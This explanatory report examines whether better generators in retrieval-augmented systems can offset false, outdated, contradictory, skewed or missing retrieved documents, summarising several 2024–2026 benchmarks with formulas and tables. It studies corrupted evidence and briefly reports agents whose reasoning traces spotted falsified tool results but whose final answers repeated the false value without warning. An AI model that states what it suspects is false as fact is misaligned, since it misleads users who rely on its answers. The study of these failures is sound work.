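# Whether Better Generation Can Compensate for Corrupted Retrieved Evidence in Retrieval-Augmented Systems

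## How retrieval-augmented systems work and how their evidence goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents found by a search component. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a pretrained language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude follow the same pattern, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. The quality of the answer depends on the documents as well as the model. Developers keep improving the models, but how far a better model can make up for worse documents is an open question.

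### One question through the pipeline

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its test of altered documents with a question about the city where an invented organisation, the Aster Institute, was founded. When a user asks a retrieval-augmented system that question, the system searches a corpus, a collection of documents such as an encyclopedia or a company's files. Software has already split those documents into short passages, called chunks, and an embedding model has turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.

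The retriever, the component that selects documents, turns the question into a vector too and looks for the passages with the closest vectors. The k best matches, or top-k, move to the next stage; k is often 5 or 10. In many working systems, a second model then reranks these candidates by comparing them with the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in a pipeline meant to resemble industry practice. The system then combines an instruction, the question and the selected passages into a prompt and sends it to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. If one passage places the founding in Northbridge in 1984, the generator answers "Northbridge".

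Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, a separate benchmark despite the similar name, put the process into symbols:

$$D_q = R(q, K), \qquad a = M_\theta(q, D_q)$$

The retriever $R$ takes the question $q$ and the corpus $K$ and returns the top-k documents $D_q$. The generator $M$ turns the question and those documents into the answer $a$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which hold its parametric knowledge, or what it learned in training. The answer depends on both the documents and this knowledge, and the notation doesn't specify which one prevails when they disagree.

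The original system of Lewis and colleagues read each passage $z$ separately and weighted the resulting predictions by how well the passage matched the question $x$. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The weight $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ grows with the similarity of the two vectors, and the formula has no term for whether $z$ is true. A passage that puts the Aster Institute in Southbridge matches the question about as well as one that puts it in Northbridge, so a retriever that uses similarity alone can hardly tell them apart.

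### Why the generator defers to the documents

A language model's memory is hard to change once training ends. Lewis and colleagues gave this as a main reason for their design, which lets developers swap the documents without retraining the model and lets users inspect what an answer is based on. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) adds that medical guidance can change faster than developers can retrain. Retrieval can also supply knowledge that a general model never learned because it is too specialized or sits in private files. It can improve accuracy substantially. In tests by Yang, Ma and Du, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 42.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly from memory and 98.6% with clean documents. The researchers had written those documents from the test questions, so 98.6% is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical corpus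 would give.

A retrieval-augmented system has to prefer its documents to the model's memory most of the time, or updating the documents would have no effect. Developers therefore write this preference into the prompt. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) instructs each generator to answer from the supplied context and to state that it cannot answer when the context holds no support. Leung and colleagues count reliance on memory as an error. When their generator was asked for a company's total liabilities, which the passages did not contain, it invented a rule for combining sums for acquisitions and financing and gave a figure of $85 million.

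Training can also encourage a generator to rely on retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues trained theirs on question-answer pairs along with retrieved passages, which rewards copying the answer from the passage whenever the passage is right. The resulting trait is usually called context faithfulness, meaning how closely an answer follows the supplied documents, whether or not they are true. A perfectly faithful generator given the wrong passage answers "Southbridge".

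### Five ways for evidence to go wrong

In this report, corrupted evidence means retrieved documents that are false, outdated, selected in a biased way or missing the needed information, whether by accident or on purpose.

The simplest case is a false statement. Zhou and colleagues change only one word in the Aster passage, from Northbridge to Southbridge, and the edited sentence still looks normal. The same kind of error occurs in ordinary records when a clerk enters the wrong value or when software misreads 123 as 132 on a scanned page.

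Documents can also contradict one another. Cattan and colleagues searched Google for the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. One page gave April 4, 2017, as the premiere and May 30 as the date of the last episode; another gave May 30 as the release date. When documents conflict like this, at least one statement is wrong, but the disagreement is a clue to the error that a system lacks when it retrieves only a single false passage.

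Outdated evidence, such as an old textbook, was correct when written but is wrong when applied to a question asked today. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of once-correct statements from dated official sources. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but guidance has since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. American courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

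A retrieved selection can be one-sided even if every passage in it is true. Among the pages that Cattan and colleagues retrieved on fasting and diabetes, one reports that a few small human studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, and another advises people with diabetes against the diet. If the top-k contained only passages like the first, a generator could summarise them without error and still give the user a false picture of the evidence.

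Finally, the passages may be irrelevant, or the needed sentence may be missing. Leung and colleagues asked which platform the company Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The retriever found the right document, but the chunk began one sentence too late, after the words "online booking platform", and the generator replied that the platform was not specified. They also asked on which stock exchange the firm Retail Emporium trades. The corpus did not contain the answer, but the top passages mentioned New York, and the generator named the New York Stock Exchange.

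All five can arise without an attacker. Besides entry and scanning errors, Yang, Ma and Du list old content that nobody removed and corpora that merge conflicting versions of a fact. A corpus with far more text on one side of a subject can skew the selection, and careless chunking loses sentences. An attacker can cause each of these conditions deliberately and also tailor a passage to one expected question.

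How often each kind occurs is less clear. Cattan and colleagues had specialists label the search results for 458 queries and found 62 conflicts due to outdated information, 115 due to conflicting opinions or research, and only 5 due to misinformation. They had picked queries likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions do not apply to everyday searches. They also suspect that search engines push misleading pages out of the first ten results. A company's internal corpus may have no such filter.

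### What "compensate" and "better generation" can mean

Suppose again that the only passage on the Aster Institute names Southbridge. A generator could compensate by answering "Northbridge" anyway. It could abstain, declining to answer because the evidence seems insufficient or untrustworthy. Or it could report the passage's claim and warn the user that it looks doubtful.

A model can notice that a result is false and still give it to the user. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, falsified the results that 14 models received from web searches, other models and a program that runs code. In some reasoning traces (the text a model produces before it answers), the model questioned the false result and even wrote down the correct value, but its final answer still gave the false one, rarely with a warning.

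The best response depends on the fault. Cattan and colleagues expect the newest figure when pages are outdated, a neutral summary of the positions when there is a real dispute, and an answer that disregards the bad source when there is misinformation. Itai and colleagues want abstention when evidence is missing or cut off, and accept either abstention or an explicit mention of the conflict when documents contradict each other. A system can avoid wrong answers by declining every question, so any test of abstention has to include clean documents, where the generator should answer.

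"Better generation", like "compensate", can mean several things. It can mean more knowledge, since a model trained on more text, or more recently, may already contain the right answer. It can mean better reasoning, such as inferring from the two *Prison Break* pages that the second probably confuses the last episode with the first. It can also mean different training or instructions that change the model's behaviour but not its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues compare a strict prompt, which makes the documents the primary source of truth even if they appear mistaken, with a soft prompt, which lets the model prefer well-known facts. Finally, it can mean a different procedure for combining documents. Lewis and colleagues had the generator process each passage separately before merging the predictions, whereas most of the systems described above put all passages into one prompt, where a bad passage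 can affect how the model interprets the good ones.

A comparison between two commercial models usually varies the first three of these together, so a higher score for one model doesn't show what helped.

### Measuring the damage

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions that a generator answers correctly with no documents. It serves as the baseline for the override rate: among the questions answered correctly closed-book, the share that become wrong once a corrupted document enters the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues use this measure for outdated documents. With $E$ for the set of questions answered correctly closed-book, $\tilde d_i$ for the corrupted document and $y_i^*$ for the right answer to question $q_i$, it reads

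$$\text{override rate} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(q_i, \tilde d_i) \neq y_i^*\right]$$

where $\hat y$ is the generator's answer and the bracket counts 1 for each wrong one. The mislead rate, which Yang, Ma and Du report, has the same form but a different base. It replaces $E$ with the set of questions that the generator answers correctly when the documents are clean.

A hypothetical example with ten questions shows how much the base matters. Generator A has little stored knowledge but is good at using the text it is given, while generator B has stored nearly everything that the documents contain.

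| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | questions 1–4 | questions 1–9 |
| Correct with clean documents | questions 1–9 | questions 1–9 |
| Correct with corrupted documents | questions 1–3 | questions 1–6 |
| Override rate | 1 of 4 = 25% | 3 of 9 = 33% |
| Mislead rate | 6 of 9 = 67% | 3 of 9 = 33% |

A is more robust by override rate, but B is much more robust by mislead rate. Both figures are correct. A gives up only one answer that it had, but it had no knowledge of its own to weigh against the document on questions 5 to 9, which the override rate leaves out. The override rate measures whether a generator abandons good knowledge, while the mislead rate is closer to what users of a corrupted corpus would experience. Subtracting one rate from the other is meaningless because their bases differ. Zhou and colleagues also warn against comparing models by such rates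 without stating how many questions each model knew beforehand.

The names of published measures do not always match these definitions. Zhou and colleagues' "misleading rate" resembles the override rate because it covers only questions the model answers correctly closed-book, but it counts an error only if the generator adopts the planted wrong answer. Yang, Song and colleagues count adoption in the same way, and they require two correct answers out of three attempts before crediting a model with knowledge, which screens out some lucky guesses. A cruder measure is the share of all questions on which the model gives the planted answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) points out that this overstates how many correct answers the model abandoned, since it would have missed some of those questions anyway.

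### Two opposed claims

One view holds that an answer can be no better than its evidence. People add retrieval for questions that a model can't answer reliably from memory, so the model's memory is a poor check on the retrieved passages where a check matters most. A well-written false passage looks like a true one, and the instruction to follow the documents applies to both. On this view, money spent on a stronger generator would be better spent maintaining the corpus.

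The opposing view is that a capable reader can recognize bad evidence. Even the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, so a generator does more than copy. Some errors are also obvious. Yang, Song and colleagues planted search results in which the chancellor of Germany was "11", which a reader can reject without knowing anything about German politics. A reader can detect other errors by comparing two pages or by checking provenance, which covers where a document comes from, who wrote it, when, and whether it still applies.

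The disagreement is over questions where the generator has information besides the corrupted passage, such as the fact itself, learned in training, a second document or a date. In the Aster Institute example, it has only a single clean-looking passage and none of this other information, so no improvement to the generator would give it a basis for answering "Northbridge".

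## What false documents do to answers

When a generator would answer correctly on its own but its only document gives a wrong answer, the result depends on whether it follows the document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* on six models that their makers have since replaced. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages about drug dosages, Olympic records, current news, and the names, places and dates in Wikipedia articles. Then they changed the answer in each page's text and gave the models the altered text with the question.

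GPT-4o repeated the text's false answer in 61% of the cases where its closed-book answer had been right. The 2024 version of Claude Opus did so in 31%. When the closed-book answer was wrong and the text was right, both models switched to the text's answer 90% of the time. Opus was therefore better at distinguishing correct text from false text, not just less likely to change its answer, even though GPT-4o led the main public ranking of chatbots at the time.

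Absurd errors misled the models less often than plausible ones. When the text changed the name of a tennis player's doubles partner from Sandy Gumulya to "Sandra Gumulya", GPT-4o gave the false name, but when the text said "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct one. The models also took fewer answers from the text when they had more confidence in their closed-book answers. Wu and colleagues found that for every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to the words of its closed-book answer, the share of answers taken from the text fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

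They used that pattern to build a simple correction. The model answers once with the text and once without it, and the system keeps the answer whose probability ranks higher among answers produced the same way. When either the model's memory or the text was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, GPT-4o also kept its own wrong answer over a correct text more often, with the rate rising from 2.1% to 8.5%. The system can therefore undo some of the damage from a false document, but only on questions the generator can answer from memory.

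### Five models and four kinds of corruption

Yang, Ma and Du published a broader test in October 2026. They started from MMLU, a standard set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference article that names the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at a subtle, a moderate and an obvious level:

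- Factual corruption names a wrong option as the correct one.
- A contradiction keeps the correct answer and adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure in the answer, for example from 100 to 10, but leaves the letter of the correct option in place.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three sentences of off-topic filler.

One corpus held all 182,546 articles. A filter restricted each search to one kind of article, so the documents changed while the retriever and its index stayed the same. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. The conditions were the 12 corrupted ones, clean articles only, no articles, and the whole corpus without a filter. The prompt was neutral and didn't ask the models to look for inconsistencies or distrust the documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with factual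 corruption averaged over its three levels.

| Model | Closed-book | Clean documents | Factual corruption | Mixed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

The models score within 1.4 points of each other on clean documents, but the gap between the best and the worst is almost 48 points under factual corruption. Testing only on clean documents would miss this difference. Closed-book accuracy doesn't predict which models do well with false documents. Qwen3-32B answers more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without documents (83.1% against 78.6%), but its accuracy is near 30% when the documents are false, while Opus stays near 75%.

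Because almost every answer is right with clean documents, the mislead rate under factual corruption is close to the drop in accuracy from the second column to the third, about 25% for Opus and 72% for Llama. The table also gives a minimum for the override rate. Qwen's accuracy fell from 83.1% without documents to 29.9% with corrupted ones, so it must have gotten wrong at least 64% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents. The same calculation gives at least 36% for Llama and 5% for Opus. Llama's mislead rate is the highest of the five largely because it answered so few questions correctly without documents.

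### Why filler does little harm and contradictions do a lot

Filler lowered the scores of four of the models by about one point and Llama's by 4.6 points. Yang, Ma and Du conclude that off-topic text is easier to discard than fluent misinformation. A simpler explanation is that the padded articles still named the correct option, so the models only had to skip some extra sentences. Numeric typos, which lowered scores by between 3.5 and 10 points, also left the correct answer's letter in place. We can't infer from either result how a generator performs when the information it needs is missing.

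The articles with contradictions gave both the right answer and a wrong one, but most models did badly on them. Sonnet 4 scored 51.0%, slightly less than when the article gave only a wrong answer. Opus 4.6 scored 89.2%, better than its closed-book result, so it could often work out which of the two statements to believe.

The moderate contradictions did the most damage. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with subtle ones, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Llama followed the same pattern, while Opus stayed between 88% and 90% at all three levels. The subtle versions qualify the false statement, which may make a generator more likely to keep the first answer. The obvious versions assert it boldly, which may look out of place in a reference article. A moderate version could pass for an ordinary correction. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, and nobody checked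 whether human readers would rank the three levels in the same order. Haiku may simply have written more convincing text when asked for "moderate" contradictions.

Whether the factual corruption was subtle or obvious made little difference, at most four points. Haiku chose the most confusable wrong option for the subtle version and a clearly inferior one for the obvious version. But even the weakest of four exam options is a possible answer, and few are as silly as "Bubbleyumya", one of the comical names that misled less in the older test.

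The results for the mixed corpus also need caution, because its "corrupted" articles include ones with filler or typos that still gave the right answer. Opus answered 95.0% of the questions correctly with this corpus, although about 79% of the articles the retriever returned were corrupted. If the retriever returned the four kinds of corrupted article equally often, about a fifth of all the returned articles gave only a wrong answer, another fifth gave both a right and a wrong one, and the rest gave only the right one. Even so, Sonnet 4 and Qwen did worse with this corpus than with no documents.

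Other features of the design limit how well the results apply to working systems. A single model wrote all the corrupted text, and two of the five tested models come from the same company, Anthropic. Multiple choice helps a generator recover because the correct answer is always among the options, whereas an open question would require the generator to produce it. MMLU questions were probably in the models' training data, which raises the closed-book scores. The companies also serve their models through different interfaces. Something similar may explain why Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored eight points lower closed-book than the older Sonnet 4. The researchers present the benchmark as a way to compare systems and kinds of corruption, and warn against using it to predict failure rates.

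### When retrieval stops paying

These figures allow a rough estimate of how bad a corpus can get before a system would do better without it. Let $e$ be the share of questions for which the retriever returns only corrupted documents, and suppose that all other questions get clean ones. Accuracy is then

$$A(e) = (1-e)\,A_{\text{clean}} + e\,A_{\text{corrupted}}$$

When $e$ = 30% and the corruption is factual, retrieval from the same corpus helps Opus 4.6 but hurts Qwen. Opus 4.6 gets 0.7 × 99.7 + 0.3 × 74.7 = 92.2%, far above its closed-book 78.6%. Qwen gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 29.9 = 79.0%, below its closed-book 83.1%.

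Setting $A(e)$ equal to closed-book accuracy gives the break-even share:

$$e^* = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{closed-book}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The numerator is what clean documents add to the model's memory, and the denominator is what it loses when false documents take their place.

| Model | Gain from clean documents (points) | Loss when they are false (points) | Break-even share |
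|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 71.4 | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 47.2 | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 70.1 | 24% |

Opus and Llama have similar break-even shares for different reasons. False documents lower Opus's accuracy only slightly, while they lower Llama's a lot, but Llama answers so few questions correctly without retrieval that even a bad corpus helps. A high break-even share therefore doesn't show that a system is trustworthy. At a corruption share of 70%, Llama would still gain from retrieval but would answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

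Under the formula, two kinds of improvement in a generator move its break-even share in opposite directions. If Qwen resisted false documents as well as Opus does, its share would rise from 24% to 67%. If it learned more answers but became no more resistant, its share would fall, because the documents would help it less.

The result assumes that the system retrieves either only clean or only corrupted documents for each question, that all of the corruption is factual, and that it affects questions at random. If false documents cluster on obscure subjects, where the generator's memory is weakest, the averages in the table don't apply to those questions. The result also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which is doubtful in medicine, for example.

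Most importantly, the formula uses clean scores that are near-perfect because the documents were written from the test questions. If clean documents led to only 90% correct answers, break-even would drop to about 75% for Opus and 11% for Qwen. Sampling error in the closed-book score alone means break-even could be anywhere from 72% to 96% for Opus and from 20% to 28% for Qwen. The ranking of the two models is much more certain than the exact percentages. The comparison is of little use for questions about private or recent matters, because closed-book accuracy there is close to zero and almost any corpus is better than none.

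### An instruction that shuts out memory

Many developers tell the generator to answer from the documents alone. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of false passages under such an instruction. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. It received three passages per question and had to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" or reply that there was not enough information. The 37 distinct questions concerned well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Simple rules altered the passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation.

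The study replaces an earlier version that had a programming error. The program altered at least one passage even in the baseline, where it should have altered none. Fasolino reran the experiment, withdrew four earlier claims and recorded how many passages each rule actually changed. The rules often found nothing to change. When the program was set to alter numbers in all three passages, it succeeded in 6% of cases.

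The corrected results are as follows. Unlike the mislead rate, the last two columns cover all answers.

| Altered passages (of 3) | Mislead rate | Answers that repeat a planted error | Answers that abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first row contains the cases in which a rule had nothing to alter. Its rate is 0.4%, so chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain the rates in the other rows. Those rates are less precise, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because some passages had more text that the rules could change, so the number of altered passages may not explain all of the increase from row to row.

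Many of the lost answers became abstentions, which are less harmful to a user than a false statement. But the model sometimes repeated a planted error even when it abstained. Of the responses that repeated a planted error, 57.6% were ones in which the model also declined to commit to an answer, for example by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient.

Two further tests show that the instruction can keep the model from using its own knowledge. With permission to do so and no passages, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when it had clean passages. It could name Colin Kaepernick's football team, the San Francisco 49ers, from memory, but when the retriever missed the relevant passage, it replied that there was not enough information. Fasolino then supplied three true passages on unrelated subjects. The model abstained in all 147 runs,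 although it could answer most of the questions without passages.

The instruction excluded the model's memory as a source, so memory couldn't fill a gap in the passages. Fasolino infers that it couldn't override a false passage either. If the model had weighed its memory against the passages, it would have answered correctly when they were irrelevant, because nothing in them contradicted what it remembered. The same kind of irrelevant text was harmless in the earlier multiple-choice benchmark, where the article still contained the right answer, but it reduced accuracy to zero here, where the passages lacked the answer.

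The inference about false passages is less secure than the one about gaps. When all three passages were altered, the model repeated the planted errors 15% of the time, far less often than a model that only copied would have. The low rate may reflect a conflict with the model's memory, or just clumsy editing. In the earlier version of the experiment, one altered context placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

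The wording of the prompt affects how often a model adopts the text's answer over its own. Wu and colleagues compared a prompt requiring strict adherence to the text with a loose one encouraging GPT-4 to use its own judgment. GPT-4 adopted the text's answer less often with the loose prompt, and the difference grew with its confidence in its own answer.

Newer models without such a restriction can go to the other extreme. In tests on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from their training when the retrieved passages were noisy. GPT-5.5 identified the relevant documents well, but the details in its answers typically didn't come from them. Both models scored higher on the official leaderboard than a more tightly controlled system that abstained when the passages lacked an answer. Answering from training offers some protection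 against a bad corpus, but a user who checks a cited document may not find the claim in it, and the system may ignore an updated document for the same reason it ignores a corrupted one.

### Misleading documents that nobody planted

In the tests described so far, researchers or their software produced the false text. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, instead collected misleading documents that already existed. They took 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated as true or false, and searched Reddit for posts about each one, collecting 16,331 in total. Eight models then judged the statements, with a warning in the prompt that the context was not always relevant or correct.

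Few of these posts contain an outright falsehood. One mentions a cost of $300 million, which a model took as evidence about a different sum of $300 billion. Another gives accurate job figures for 2024, which led models to reject a true statement about job growth in the 2000s. A user's complaint about high taxes was taken as support for a claim about a tax rise. To catch such errors, a reader has to check whether the post and the statement refer to the same thing, which doesn't always require knowing the right answer.

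All eight models did worse with five posts from ordinary retrieval than with no posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6% and DeepSeek R1 from 70.0% to 57.8%, while o4-mini, a small reasoning model, lost only half a percentage point. Given only posts labelled as misleading, every model scored between 27% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the misleading posts were selected for having already misled a model. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each statement from a single post and labeled the post misleading if the verdict was wrong. The posts don't mislead only GPT-4, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with the labels, and GPT-4o lost less accuracy than the other commercial models. But only 788 of the statements have a misleading post, and these may be harder than the rest.

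The loss under ordinary retrieval is better evidence, although it reflects a poor corpus as well as the models' poor use of the posts. Only 36% of the statements had at least one supporting post, and a serious fact-checking service would not rely on Reddit alone. Most posts were unrelated, and these also did harm, lowering Llama 3's accuracy from 61.1% to 50.2%, about the level of guessing.

Corrective RAG, an existing remedy, scores the retrieved documents and searches the web when the scores are low. It made an older model, Llama 2, less accurate than it was without documents. The model judged 50.6% of the statements correctly without documents and 37.2% with Corrective RAG. The method searched the web in 70% of cases and often added more noise.

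The researchers also gave 64 of the statements to four people, first without and then with a post. The two who knew little about politics improved with the posts, and the two experts stayed at the same high level. Four people are too few to compare reliably with the models, but their results suggest that a careful reader can learn something useful from the posts.

### How sure the wrong answers sound

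Users could allow for corrupted evidence if answers based on it sounded less certain. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested this with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly closed-book and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages, with zero to three of them false. A language model wrote the false passages in an encyclopedic style, and the prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

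| False passages (of 3) | Override rate, GPT-4o | Override rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers when given clean passages (first row) and 42 when given three false ones (last row), so the false content accounts for only 14 of the losses. Going from no false passages to one made a difference of only three questions. The clean passages came from an automatic keyword search of Wikipedia, and nobody verified that they contained the answer. A reader who saw only the last row would blame false documents for errors that ordinary retrieval caused.

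Yigit-Sert also graded the wording of each answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive. For both models, wrong answers given with three false passages scored on average 1.6 points higher than wrong answers given with clean passages. Because the scale ends at 2, the wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so the models mostly hedged when clean passages didn't help. With false passages, they stated errors as facts, for instance that the human brain has 97 billion neurons, although the answer from memory had been about 86 billion. The size of the effect is uncertain because one person graded a small sample and the two averages cover different questions.

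Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem, at least with small models. *NOVA* (2026) had two models with 8 billion parameters state their confidence along with each answer. Their average confidence was about the same whether they were given only the correct passage or also false passages that contradicted it, so high confidence was a poor indicator that an answer was right. Completely irrelevant passages also made the models overconfident.

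## What skewed retrieval does to answers

True documents can also distort answers if the selection is one-sided, as with the pages on fasting and diabetes. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, give the example of a user who asks for a famous singer. The answer may be Michael Jackson or Whitney Houston, depending on which page is retrieved, and both are correct. But if the retriever returns a page about a man for nine out of ten such questions, users will mostly read about men. Checking any one document or answer won't reveal this bias, because it appears only across many questions.

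### Measuring a lean

Kim and colleagues measure such patterns with a score that compares two opposing groups, such as women and men or conservatives and liberals. For a text $s$, $b_1(s)$ is 1 if the text relates to the first group and 0 if it doesn't, and $b_2(s)$ does the same for the second group. The score is the average difference over a set $S$ of texts:

$$b = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(b_1(s)-b_2(s)\big)$$

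The score runs from −1 to +1. In the gender test, −1 means that every text is about men and +1 that every text is about women, so −0.5 could mean 75 texts about men and 25 about women. In the politics test, −1 means entirely liberal and +1 entirely conservative.

The same formula measures bias in each part of the system. Corpus bias is calculated from the whole collection of documents, and the bias of the embedder, the retriever's embedding model, from the top document for each question. The embedder's bias includes any corpus bias, because the embedder can only choose from documents in the corpus. The generator's own bias is calculated from its answers without documents, and the output bias from its answers with them.

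A score of zero doesn't mean the answers are accurate, and the labels behind the score are uncertain. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini decide which group most of the texts related to. On a sample of political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

### A biased retriever meets a biased generator

The researchers tested six generators from 2024: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. The gender questions asked for the name of one public figure, and the political questions offered a liberal and a conservative answer. Without retrieved documents, all six generators named men more often, with scores between −0.51 and −0.67. On politics, the Llama models and Mistral leaned strongly liberal, while the Gemma models stayed near the centre.

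Kim and colleagues then retrained a small embedder, with 109 million parameters, to prefer documents about women or documents with conservative views. By varying the amount and method of training, they produced 60 versions for each topic, or 120 in all. They picked 20 versions per topic that covered the full range of biases and connected each one to all six generators, which received one document per question. The output bias $R$ followed roughly a straight line:

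$$R = s \cdot E + L + \epsilon$$

Here $E$ is the embedder's bias and $L$ is the generator's own bias. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of any change in the embedder's bias that reaches the output, and $\epsilon$ covers other influences, such as how relevant the documents are. If $s$ is 1, changing the embedder's bias by 0.2 changes the output's bias by 0.2, while if $s$ is 0, the same change has no effect on the output's bias.

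Setting $R$ to zero gives the embedder bias that would balance the answers, $E^* = -(L+\epsilon)/s$. If the generator leans towards men, $L+\epsilon$ is negative and $E^*$ is positive, so the embedder has to lean towards women. For the three Llama models and the larger Gemma, $E^*$ on gender was between +0.32 and +0.38. If each document is about only one gender, about two thirds of the retrieved documents have to be about women.

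The political results vary more. The ordinary embedder had a bias of −0.43 on these questions. The last column below is an estimate that assumes a straight line between the ordinary embedder's result and the balance point.

| Generator | Bias without documents | Bias with ordinary embedder | Embedder bias that balances the answers | Estimated bias with a neutral embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | −0.29 |
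| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | +0.02 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that an embedder with the opposite bias usually works better than a neutral one. This is clearly true for gender, where, by the same estimate, a neutral embedder would leave an output bias of −0.31 to −0.37. On politics, it also holds for Mistral and the smallest Llama, but a neutral embedder would do almost as well for Llama 405B, and the documents hardly affect Gemma 27B's output.

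In these estimates, a generator's bias without documents is also a poor predictor of its bias with them. Llama 405B scores −0.81 on its own but would score close to zero with neutral documents, so the documents seem to replace most of its own bias instead of adding to it. The prompt's instruction to choose the best political answer based on the context probably contributed.

In these experiments the retriever compensates for the generator, the reverse of what developers usually hope for. Retraining the embedder takes little compute because it is thousands of times smaller than Llama 405B, and light retraining barely affected its usefulness for other searches. On a standard retrieval benchmark, the ordinary embedder scored 0.526, the versions that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and the worst of the political versions scored 0.481. A simpler remedy, picking at random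 among the top eight documents, had no effect because most of those documents leaned the same way.

The method failed on Qwen 2 7B, which had such a strong political lean and such low sensitivity that no embedder could balance its answers. The right amount of reverse bias also differs between generators, and finding it requires a trial run with similar questions, documents and sensitivity. For example, an embedder tuned for Mistral would push Llama 405B's answers well to the conservative side.

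### Several documents at once

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the straight-line relation from one document to several in May 2026. Each rank $p$ in the list of $k$ documents gets its own weight $w_p$:

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + c$$

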